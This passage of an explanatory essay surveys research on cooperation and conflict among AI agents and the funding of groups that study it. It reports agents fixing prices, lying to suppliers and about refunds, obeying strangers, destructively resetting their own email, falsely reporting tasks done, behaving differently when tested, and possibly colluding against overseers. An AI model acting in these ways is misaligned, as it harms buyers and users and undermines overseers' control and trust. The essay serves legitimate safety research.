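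Suppose the wholesale price is 10, and three sellers charge 15 and share 300 customers equally. Each earns 500 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 14 gets all 300 customers and earns 1,200 that round. But if the others respond with a price war that leaves nobody any profit, the seller would have earned more by staying at 15 for three rounds, which would have brought in 1,500. Colluding can therefore be the sensible choice for agents that care only about profit and expect to compete again.

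With a private channel, the agents started colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Matching prices alone wouldn't prove collusion, because fierce competition also drives identical sellers to the same price, so it matters how far above 10 that price stays. Still, cutting off private messages evidently isn't enough to make agents act independently.

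The testing company Andon Labs studies the same temptation in a longer task called Vending-Bench Arena. Each agent runs its own simulated vending machine at the same location and can email its competitors. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the company's tests of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also found lies about refunds and attempts to dictate a competitor's prices by controlling its supplies.

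Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 attributes part of this to training. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and found that this training had contributed to dishonesty. It dropped the training for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs then found none of the earlier lying or power-seeking in Opus 4.8, though the model still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors.

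Opus 4.8 was also easier to cheat. In Vending-Bench 2, where a single agent runs the business, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted prices about twice as high. At the highest reasoning setting, its final balance was $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At a lower setting, Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 and Opus 4.7 with $7,971. The smaller gap suggests that part of the loss at the highest setting was unrelated to honesty. Andon Labs thinks Opus 4.8 reasoned so much at that setting that it filled its working memory and lost track of earlier events.

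Even so, Anthropic had trouble producing a model that doesn't exploit other agents and that they can't exploit. Anderson expects this to get harder as companies train more agents together. Training agents to compete may teach them to fight for power over one another, while training them to work as a team may make them too willing to abandon their own task for the group's.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that lying and power-seeking returned with Claude Fable 5. For example, Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. Because five runs are few, Andon Labs also used other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This is still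 weak evidence, because a gap this wide would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to form cartels.

Fable 5 may have colluded more than Opus 4.8 partly because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents. But the share of its emails in which it tried to coordinate was also more than twice as high. In one run it wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal even in a simulation, but later considered a deal that it could pass off as "market stabilization".

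Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that GPT-5.5 won its Arena round without breaking the rules, simply by charging less. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so Sol gave up one cent of profit per bottle for a chance at most of the sales. Economists have long known that cartels are unstable for this reason. A regulator might welcome Sol's undercutting, but an agent that breaks agreements so easily would also be a poor partner in an arms treaty.

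### Does capability bring cooperation?

If Dafoe's super-cooperative AGI hypothesis is right, one might expect today's more capable models to cooperate at least somewhat better than weaker ones, and in some tests they do. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had models bargain over supply contracts when one side knew things the other didn't, and compared them with an ideal negotiator that updates its beliefs correctly after every offer. In theory, rational agents in this setting close any worthwhile deal within two rounds. More capable models captured more of the possible gains and were less likely to sign contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

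This is encouraging, because private information is one of Fearon's main explanations for war. But a buyer and a supplier who can't agree only lose a sale, so the study doesn't show what the same models would do if one could gain by threatening to ruin the other.

Groups also have to combine what their members know. Anthropic tested this with a "hidden profile", a task that psychologists have long used with people. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, A and B. All four know the same two points in A's favour, and each also knows a different point in B's favour. Each agent therefore sees two reasons for A and one for B, although the group has four reasons for B. The agents will choose correctly only if they mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

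Anthropic ran 400 such decisions per model, on hiring, investments and property. Mythos 5 groups chose the better option about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so most of these groups failed because they didn't share and weigh the facts.

Another test required agents to be more suspicious. An agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar by noticing contradictions, but Anthropic didn't tell the agent that any scout might be unreliable. On a task about choosing routes, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Developers can't fix both problems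 by changing how trusting agents are in general, because listening to a lone dissenter helps in the hidden profile test but hurts in the scout test.

Newer models improved less evenly when they had to build something together. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours creating a text-based fantasy game. In the groups of 80, agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, both shared files and completed most of its changes, though its games, like all the others, were bad.

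Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual models naturally produces coordination. That seems a little too pessimistic given its own results, since Mythos 5 was far better than older models at pooling information, spotting a liar and ending a fight. The tendency to start fights or fix prices, however, has not clearly declined. The ability to reach agreements helps in forming cartels as well as treaties, so better bargaining skill alone won't determine which one people get.

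The effects of capability and training are also hard to separate, because each new model differs from the last in both. Price-fixing fell from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and rose again with Fable 5. That pattern looks more like the effect of training choices than of steadily growing ability, though two changes of direction are hardly enough to establish this.

### Instructions and surroundings

The agents' instructions partly explain their behaviour. The sellers were told to maximise profit, and each agent in the programming test had a goal that ruled out the others' goals. The experiments therefore don't show that models are inclined to form cartels regardless of their instructions. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 had the same task in the Arena as Fable 5 and never agreed to fix prices.

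In GovSim, agents lasted significantly longer when Piatti and colleagues added one sentence asking them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did, which is called universalisation. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording, which includes a specific number for how much everyone can take before the resource shrinks. Agents given this number have less to calculate themselves. Piatti and colleagues think that most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches, so the number may have helped as much as the moral idea.

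Other instructions made little difference. In the game-building test, Anthropic told some groups simply to form teams, gave others a list of roles, and in a third version put one agent in charge of the rest, but the games were equally poor. A prompt can probably supply a missing fact or goal more easily than a missing skill. Circumstances that seem irrelevant can also affect behaviour. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) is about how an agent negotiates differently when its user is present.

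Agents also interact with people who aren't their overseers. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents that ran around the clock, four based on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and almost unlimited control of their own virtual computers, and could talk with people and one another in a chat service. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents normally or tried to trick them.

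The researchers found at least ten serious security breaches. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, revealed private information and accepted false identities. They damaged their own systems, passed unsafe practices on to other agents, and reported jobs as finished when they weren't.

In one case, a researcher who wasn't the agent's owner asked it to keep a made-up password secret, then pressed it to delete the email that mentioned the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After asking twice for confirmation, it reset its whole email setup without reliably checking that the secret was gone. The agent lost access to its mail, and its owner lost a working email assistant because of a stranger's request. Single-system alignment, as Christiano defines it, assumes that a system knows who its overseer is, but this agent acted as though anyone who kept asking might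 be its overseer.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures are possible, which takes only one example, and didn't try to measure how often they happen. They also ignored the safety advice for the software they used, whose makers didn't intend it for several users at once. The agents needed constant human help. One of them kept answering the same emails until people told it to reply only to unread ones. The study therefore didn't test what independent agents would do over a long period.

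An agent's surroundings also include other agents. Anderson cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved more unethically than the same model did alone. He also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who studied harmful ideas spreading from agent to agent and found that the risk is currently easy to reduce. Anderson suspects this result may partly reflect how hard it is to imitate the ideas that would really spread.

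In all these tests, a model may notice that it is being tested. Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because the customers were only part of a simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a cartel because the simulation might include a punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. A test may therefore exaggerate how badly models would treat real customers if they think nothing real is at stake, or make them look safer than they are if they behave well only because they expect a penalty.

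Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could easily tell its fully simulated safety tests from records of real use. Suppressing the model's internal signs of this awareness changed its behaviour only modestly, which is somewhat reassuring, but those experiments didn't cover markets or disputes with other agents. Some researchers warn against reading too much into their simulations. *TradeWar* (2026), where agents negotiate an invented trade dispute, describes itself as a limited research tool that doesn't predict real events.

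### Copies and rivals

GovSim, Welfare Diplomacy's basic games and nearly all of Anthropic's tests used copies of one model. Copies are a good stand-in for a company's own agents, but may not be for the systems of rival companies or governments, which are the main concern in most arguments about bargaining failure.

Copies of the same model behave unusually alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time in an early version of the game-building test, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a writing workshop with no assigned subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. This similarity is harmless in a workshop, but it can be disastrous when agents have to share a scarce resource.

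In a demonstration by Anthropic, agents shared a computer system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Each agent could see an advantage in asking more often, but when they all did, hardly any work got done. A shared forum where agents can agree on rules might prevent this, but only if the agents want to use it.

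Copies can also do badly when they talk to each other. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Tennenholtz's programs can cooperate because each checks whether the other is identical and bases its choice on the result. Being identical doesn't help agents that don't use that fact. The copies in the programming test had the same training and habits but still mistook one another for enemies.

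Tests with copies probably exaggerate the danger of tacit collusion, since sellers that think alike will find it easier to arrive at the same price without talking. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. The same tests could understate the danger of conflict, because rival systems may have different ideas of fairness and at least some of their developers will have trained them to win. The greedy newcomer in GovSim and the exploiters in Welfare Diplomacy suggest that cooperation among copies can be much less robust to outsiders than it looks.

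Companies also have more reason to study copies of the same model. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will train models to split work among many instances, because this saves time and improves results on hard problems. One of Anthropic's research tools did 90% better on an internal test with several agents than with one, though it used almost four times as much text. Epoch AI expects this kind of teamwork to come first, and leaves open how agents from different companies with competing interests will behave.

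The Arena is among the few tests that mix models from different companies. In the contest between Opus 5, Sol and Kimi K3, the agents wrote to one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), so they negotiated much as strangers would. Models from three companies could still set up a cartel, so collusion doesn't require copies of the same model. But GPT-5.5 and Sol behaved differently, which is a reason not to treat "an OpenAI model" or "a Claude model" as a fixed type of opponent. If a company had tested its agent against a rival's model last spring, the results would have been misleading by summer.

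Sol could break its promise because nothing in the game enforced it. None of these experiments tests what models do when they can irrevocably commit to a demand or a threat, and commitment races depend on that ability. The simulated negotiations that CLR plans would come closer to testing this.

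## Whether useful work can be done now, and whether it could do harm

Nobody has yet put AI systems in a position to make irrevocable threats against one another. A person may doubt that alignment is enough to prevent conflict, and that later systems will avoid it by themselves, yet still think it is too early to study the problem or that studying it will make things worse. Many of these objections come from people who do or fund this research.

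### Theory and tests that may not fit later systems

Much of the theory describes agents that can read one another's programs or verify one another's promises. If later systems can't do this, the theory may never apply to them. In a 2021 account of its work, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) described an algorithm for AI systems that keep learning after release. Developers would agree on a goal and a set of learning methods, and would punish anyone who departed from them. CLR acknowledged that the algorithm probably has little real-world use, but said that it had helped the researchers see the strategic questions and learn the field.

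The same account raises a general problem with bargaining techniques. Agents that badly want a deal may find good techniques without help, while misaligned agents may not want to use any. The techniques are useful only to agents that want a deal and would otherwise fail to get one. Agents that commit too early are an example, but nobody knows how common they will be. This is one reason CLR also studies what causes a desire to harm others.

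Experiments at least use real agents, but later agents may behave differently. Cecilia Elena Tilli, an associate director at the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds this research, explains why in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. She doubts that "another round of Prisoner's Dilemma" will help, for these reasons:

- Simple games leave out most of a real dispute. In complicated games, it is hard to tell whether an agent cooperates because it is cooperative or because it reasons well.
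- Rewording a game can change a model's choices even if the payoffs stay the same. Models have probably also read about the famous games in training.
- Current models aren't very strategic. A model that holds back because it hasn't noticed that building up pays may look peaceful, and a more capable successor may not hold back.
- A game that resembles no real use is easy for a model to recognise as a test.

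The point about strategy is probably the most outdated. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided their work among hundreds of peers and rarely gave up. But persistence in cheating on a test is weak evidence of how an agent would treat a rival with demands of its own.

Tilli still wants researchers to work now, by studying separate properties of agents, such as spite, keeping promises even at a disadvantage, or judging whom to trust. In some experiments, they would change one property and measure how a group's results change, as Piatti and colleagues did with their sentence about universalisation. In others, they would measure how strongly a model has the property. To test for spite, for example, they could have a model divide a budget, grade a competitor's work and set prices, and count how often it gives up something to make another party worse off. These tasks don't look like textbook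 games, and researchers can repeat them on each new model.

This approach has gaps too. Tilli notes that the dispositions of current models mostly reflect training to be helpful and harmless, so studying them may reveal little about agents trained for other purposes. If researchers leave out an important property or define it badly, they may have to redo much of the work. She would therefore keep simulations as a check, in which researchers predict a result from the agents' properties and then see whether it occurs. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a version of the paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, adds properties that appear only when agents interact. Without them, the approach would miss group failures that tests of single agents can't reveal.

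The Cooperative AI Foundation asks grant applicants to justify why their results should apply to advanced agents in complex settings. This discourages careless claims, but applicants can't know whether their results will apply. CLR calls it "unclear" how well evidence from current AI systems will transfer. It expects to learn from repeating and improving its tests, and if the results are disappointing, it plans to put more effort into theory and into preparing for AI research assistants. This seems reasonable, because a test can stay useful much longer than its results for any one model, which may be out of date within months.

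### Measuring something that rarely happens

Suppose one serious dispute in 1,000 between AI systems would end in catastrophe, and a new training method halves that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 disputes with the method and as many without it. They could simulate that many, but they would have to show that the simulations resemble reality.

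Mistakes that could lead to a catastrophe are easier to count than catastrophes themselves. If a model recommends a reckless commitment once in 200 conversations, a tester who runs 600 conversations has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tester can then change the model and count again, but still has to assume that fewer bad recommendations will mean fewer wars.

CLR's 2021 account describes a useful measure that doesn't require a catastrophe. In one game, two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Both would rather attend either concert together than go separately. Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a repeated version of this game with LOLA, a method in which each agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other learns. They then paired agents from separate training runs, as if two companies had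 built them. These agents often chose different concerts, although separately trained agents did not have this trouble in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

The average result of such pairings is called a cross-play score. A developer who tested only agents that had trained together would have missed the failure. The agents were far simpler than today's, but the lesson about testing doesn't depend on their simplicity.

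Good measures can also mislead once developers optimize for them. Mukobi and colleagues' "Welfare Diplomacy" warns that systems fitted too closely to a benchmark may look more cooperative in tests than they are in use. Test material may also end up in a model's training data. Keeping tests secret and changing them often would reduce both problems but make the results harder for outsiders to check.

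It is also hard to know what to measure before anything has gone wrong. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of its online course, points out that before the first car accidents, people might not have predicted how important seat belts would be. Researchers are in a somewhat better position now because groups of AI agents have already had accidents. The sabotage in Anthropic's programming test and the attack on Hugging Face suggest things to measure, such as how long agents fight before asking a person for help.

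### What companies will pay for anyway

A sceptic can expect companies to pay for this research, because they want agents that work well together. That argument is convincing for some problems. According to Hammond and colleagues, agents with the same goal are most likely to miscoordinate where one person or company deploys several of them on a shared task. The person or company deploying them bears the loss when the agents interfere with each other, and will choose a better product if there is one, so a charity that funds the same research may add little.

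Incentives to prevent a failure are weaker when the loss falls on somebody else. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American rule that drivers should move right for emergency vehicles, and another on the Indian rule that they should move left. When the two models drove together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models are old, but two sensible conventions can clash even when the models following them are capable. When cars block an ambulance, the patient suffers more than either carmaker, and neither carmaker can set a common rule alone.

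| Problem | Who bears the loss | Would companies pay to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's agents undo each other's work | The customer | Yes |
| Cars from two makers follow different conventions | Their owners and other road users | Partly, if the makers agree on a standard |
| Two companies' agents sabotage each other | Both companies and bystanders | Partly, but each would like the other to pay |
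| Sellers' agents fix prices | Buyers | No, because the sellers profit |

Suppose a safeguard would prevent 30 units of expected damage: 6 to its developer, 6 to a rival and 18 to other people. If it costs 10, neither company will buy it alone, but both could gain by sharing the cost. If it costs 20, they won't buy it even together, although it would prevent more damage than it costs. Laws that make companies pay for harm to outsiders would help, but only if someone can show which agents caused the harm.

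In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA invited proposals for work on large populations of agents. The announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, predicts that market forces will solve some problems while others "fall through the gaps". It notes that most teams of agents today are each run by a single actor, but that agents deployed by different actors are beginning to share digital infrastructure.

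The funders want realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces, and studies of how abilities and failures arise in networks of agents. They also want researchers to stress-test systems for identity, reputation and commitment, and to develop ways of monitoring whole populations of agents. They don't say which problems they expect companies to solve. Companies that take payments from agents will probably fund some work on identity, but they have much less reason to study small harms to many people who aren't their customers.

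Tilli expects strong financial incentives to build agents with some of the dangerous properties on her list, and she sees little prospect of regulating those properties. In these cases, she thinks the practical question may be how to limit the damage once companies deploy such agents.

### Skills that also help threats and cartels

Abilities that help agents cooperate can also help them harm people, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) discusses. For example, criminals use cryptocurrencies and reputation systems to trade with one another, which leaves everyone else worse off. The same abilities can help an agent get what it wants through threats or force. An agent that understands its rival can use that knowledge to find a deal that suits both sides or to find the rival's weak point. Learning to make honest statements credible may also teach an agent to lie convincingly.

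Researchers can't simply leave coercion out of work on cooperation. Contracts work partly because each side accepts a punishment for breaking them, and competition between groups may be one of the best ways to teach cooperation within each group. The Cooperative AI Foundation also warns about "opponent shaping", in which one agent influences how another learns. It thinks that essentially every ability to influence others can be used for good or harm, and that a misaligned system with such abilities would be much more dangerous than one without them.

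The Foundation's course also states that there is no clear technical line between cooperation and collusion. Five agents can preserve a lake by agreeing to catch 10 tons of fish each, and three sellers can cheat their customers by agreeing to charge $15 each. In both cases, each agent holds back as long as the others do. Training that rewards agents for keeping such agreements could teach them to collude as well as cooperate. Mukobi and colleagues, who want to encourage cooperation, say it is unclear how to do so without helping AI systems collude against their overseers.

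Dafoe and colleagues reply with the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to benefit society as a whole. Cooperators gain directly, while outsiders suffer only from side effects, which are often smaller. Gains in cooperative skill also add up, whereas gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train. They also cite the historical shift from tribes to cities and then to larger states.

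The argument that improvements in coercion cancel out works only if everyone improves, so it fails if AI systems get better at coercion and people don't. Dafoe and colleagues extend the argument to destructive weapons, since leaders with nuclear weapons have become more cautious towards one another. But a few decades without nuclear war is limited evidence about such a rare disaster. The historical argument also has a problem, because the success of large states doesn't show that outsiders benefited when those states often conquered their smaller neighbours.

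Another reply, from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), is that AI systems that cooperate well could rein in those that seek power. This would work only if the cooperating systems were inclined to do it. In the attack on Hugging Face, cooperation helped the attackers, and almost none of the agents considered alerting people. The paper would also restrict the research to work that doesn't advance AI in general too much. That would probably rule out some research on teamwork, because agents that work better in teams are better at almost everything.

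A more cautious reply is that researchers should develop the safer abilities first, as one might want seat belts before fast cars. The Foundation concedes that nobody yet clearly knows which parts of Cooperative AI are the safer ones. Researchers in the field consider the risks each time they choose a project or publish a result. The Foundation advises them to consult colleagues who care about safety, because they can't take back what they publish.

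### Whether research can favour promises over threats

Credible commitment is a good test of this reply, because it makes both promises and threats more believable. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitment devices requiring every party's consent, such as contracts, may favour cooperation over coercion.

In the arms race described earlier, both governments would sign a treaty that punishes whichever one builds up its arms. But if A wanted to bind itself to attack unless B handed over territory, B wouldn't sign. A service that enforced only commitments signed by both sides would therefore allow the treaty and block the threat.

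But consent doesn't protect outsiders. Three shops could sign an agreement to fix prices, and two countries could sign a pact to attack a third. B might also sign an unfair contract because A can already threaten it in some other way. So the service would need rules about what an agreement may contain.

A ban on commitments that parties make alone would also block some useful ones. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each American state that joins commits to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only if enough other states do the same. Each state makes its own commitment, but together the commitments work like a contract. Allowing only conditional commitments wouldn't separate promises from threats either, since "I will attack unless you pay" is also conditional.

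The biggest difficulty is that an advanced agent may not need an outside institution to enforce its commitments. If it can build a successor and prove what the successor will do, it can make a credible threat without anyone's consent. Promises have some advantage because, as Leskelä points out, a target can refuse to inspect a threat, but simple machines for retaliation need little inspection. Research on contracts and the institutions that enforce them can therefore favour promises, but research that makes agents better at binding their future behaviour is much harder to limit to cooperative uses.

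### When a remedy changes the bargaining

An intervention can also backfire by making an agent too soft or too stubborn. An agent trained to accept anything better than war will get poor offers from rivals that know this. If two agents are trained to insist on incompatible shares, they will fight. Anthropic seems to have run into this problem in a commercial setting with Opus 4.8, which was more honest than Opus 4.7 but easier to cheat.

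In reply, CLR proposes safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which change what happens after bargaining fails but not the demands themselves. In one of its examples, two AI systems are choosing the values of a successor. A demands half the say, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With an SPI, both keep their demands but agree that if the demands clash, they will fight for control without doomsday devices. Neither system looks weaker for agreeing to this, but they still end up fighting.

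The prospect of milder fights may still raise demands, as described earlier, possibly long before any bargaining. Oesterheld worries that people who know their AI system will have a surrogate goal in 20 years might make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how they train their systems. The demands would then differ from what they would have been without the surrogate goal. CLR credits Lukas Finnveden and James Faville with the earlier objection about outsiders who bargain harder against SPI users.

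Suppose 2% of disputes end in a fight that does 100 units of damage, for an average of 2 units per dispute. If SPIs reduce the damage to 10 units in fights with the 80% of rivals that use them, the average falls to 28 units per fight and 0.56 per dispute. But if higher demands then make fights four times as common, the average per dispute rises to 2.24, which is more than the original 2. If fights became only three times as common, the average would be 1.68, so SPIs would still help.

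To limit other side effects, CLR plans to look for narrow, obvious mistakes in how models reason about SPIs rather than change their general style of bargaining. This aim is less likely to backfire, but it does not address most causes of conflict.

### Which work the objections hit hardest

Predictions about advanced AI based on how current models play famous games are the easiest to criticise, and Tilli would replace much of this work. Research on teamwork among one customer's agents is more likely to produce reliable results, but companies will pay for much of it, and it could make agents better at colluding. The riskiest work makes agents better at making binding commitments and at persuading or punishing others, especially while nobody knows how to align the agents.

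The case for cross-play tests between agents from different developers is stronger, because they measure a failure that researchers can observe now and no single company has much reason to organise them. Removing rewards for spite has uncertain benefits, but it also looks fairly safe, since Macé and colleagues expect its side effects to be small.

Theory about rare, catastrophic conflicts is the hardest to judge. CLR argued in 2021 that preventing only the worst conflicts should be easier than making AI go well in every respect. But it also said that general alignment work might be the best way to prevent conflict too, and that if alignment has already failed, steering a misaligned system could be harder than preventing the failure would have been. CLR still thought the work was worth trying because so few people had tried it that even early attempts would show whether it was promising. That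 argument is weaker after five more years of research, and CLR has since changed its agenda.

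## Money and people since 2020

Charity accounts provide a check on the claim that few people do this work. Two British charities specialise in it. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) does its own research, and the Cooperative AI Foundation mainly funds research by others. Together they spent about £4.1 million in 2024. CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) lists an average of 17 staff that year, and Open Charities' *Cooperative AI Foundation* lists six employees for the Foundation.

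The table uses two pages from the Charity Commission's register, *Financial history Center on Long-Term Risk* and *Financial history Cooperative AI Foundation*.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLR: income | £3.38m | £3.04m | £2.31m |
| CLR: spending | £1.72m | £2.01m | £2.36m |
| Foundation: income | £2.42m | £1.97m | £2.37m |
| Foundation: spending | £0.09m | £2.35m | £1.73m |
| Foundation: grants to institutions | £0 | £1.80m | £0.75m |

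These figures leave out AI companies, universities and government agencies, and part of the money paid for things other than research on conflict.

### CLR's budget and its change of direction

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began with volunteers in July 2013 and spent $28,422 in 2014, according to its *Transparency* (2026). It was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, until the end of 2021, and then became an independent charity in London.

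The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has had unsteady income. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), CLR blamed "recent events" for a shortfall. It cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. The shortage didn't last. Income in 2023 was about £1 million more than the £2.06 million forecast in *CLR Budget 2023*.

CLR's spending grew by more than a third between 2022 and 2024, but that overstates the growth in research. About £1 million of the £2.36 million it spent in 2024, or 42%, went on offices, including rent, maintenance, a provision for repairs to the premises it was leaving, and the write-off of improvements it had made there. Staff costs fell from £937,000 to £857,000, although the average number of staff rose from 13 to 17. This may be partly because ten summer fellows joined as interns for two months. The 17 also include people who run the organisation,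 so fewer than 17 were full-time researchers.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to spend £1.50 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Budget*. That figure excludes depreciation and the CLR Fund, which makes grants to other researchers. On the same basis, CLR spent £1.94 million in 2024. Cheaper offices account for all of the planned decrease of about £440,000, because CLR expected office costs to fall from £602,000 to £153,000. It planned to spend £880,000 on employees, slightly more than in 2024.

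The larger change was in who led the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and what its researchers worked on. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor became research director, but Taylor left in August, and Niels Warncke now leads the empirical research. CLR took on four summer fellows that year, although it received a record number of applications. It says it kept the group small so that each fellow would have good supervision.

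The researchers now work mainly on two subjects. The empirical team studies "personas", the characters that a language model can take on. It helped discover emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour behaves maliciously in general. It also led work on inoculation prompting, a remedy in which developers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when not asked. The conceptual team works on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) and has started to draft policies that AI companies could adopt. It also works on "acausal" trade, deals between agents that can't communicate but can reason about what each other would do.

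Much of the work on personas is single-system alignment. CLR has an s-risk reason for doing it, since it considers a malicious persona an especially dangerous failure, but a researcher with no interest in conflict between AI systems could do the same experiments. In a project closer to the subject, CLR has tested whether training a model on constant-sum games, in which one player can gain only what another loses, makes it spiteful in general. It hadn't published the results by the time of the review.

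For 2026, CLR asked donors for $400,000. It wanted to hire one to three people for the work on personas, one researcher to study when its interventions might backfire, and a community coordinator. The research on backfiring would help the SPI work indirectly, but none of the posts was for designing SPIs or getting companies to use them. CLR has published more than almost anyone on catastrophic bargaining, but it planned to grow mainly in other areas.

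### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, according to *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), the Foundation's advertisement for the post. An older advertisement, *Chief Operating Officer*, names the donor as the Center on Emerging Risk Research. This is apparently an earlier name for Macroscopic Ventures, so both advertisements refer to the same gift.

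Macroscopic also funds CLR, which has previously advised it on grants. Clifton joined the Foundation's board in June 2025. More than half of CLR's income in 2023 came from "related parties" (people and organisations with close ties to a charity), but this fell to about a fifth in 2024. CLR has other institutional donors, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Still, if Macroscopic stopped funding this work, both specialist charities would lose money at once.

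From 2022 to 2024 the Foundation spent £4.17 million, including £2.55 million in grants to institutions. At $1.25 to the pound, the total is about $5.2 million, or roughly a third of the original commitment. Its grants to institutions fell by more than half between 2023 and 2024. This is weak evidence of a decline, because charities often record a multi-year grant in the year they promise it, and one large round can distort the figures.

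The Cooperative AI Foundation also supports doctoral students. It chose 14 fellows from 240 applicants for 2026 (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026). Applications had risen by 35%, which implies about 178 the year before. Fellows receive money for conferences and computing. A few of the highest-ranked, called Scholars, can also get up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for three years.

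Fewer than 6% of applicants got a place, so more people seem to want to do this research than there are funded positions. But the fellowship covers a much wider field than conflict between AI systems. Several fellows study how AI can help groups deliberate or reach consensus, and others study collusion or social norms. Of the 14 descriptions the Foundation published, only one mentions avoiding catastrophic conflict, and two others mention negotiation.

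The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) lists the Foundation's senior managers as a research director, a managing director and a manager for people and operations. The Foundation had no chief executive until it appointed Brigit Goebelbecker, who starts in October 2026. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced the appointment on 8 September. Goebelbecker comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where she worked on strategy while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. When the Foundation advertised the job, it asked for somebody who could find a wider range of donors. It also warned that its "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means" might need to change, so its past grants may be a poor guide to its future ones.

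### The $10 million call

The range of donors has already begun to widen. In June 2026, the Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA issued a call for research on large populations of agents, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) puts the total funding at up to $10 million.

Under the rules in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, applicants could ask for up to $300,000, or for between $300,000 and $1 million, for projects lasting one or two years. The total would pay for ten awards of $1 million or 33 of $300,000. Companies can take part but can't lead a project, and applicants have to explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem.

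If a researcher costs $150,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 33 researchers for two years. That is more people than CLR and the Foundation together employed in 2024, so the call could noticeably enlarge a small field, at least for a while.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the research agenda in four areas:
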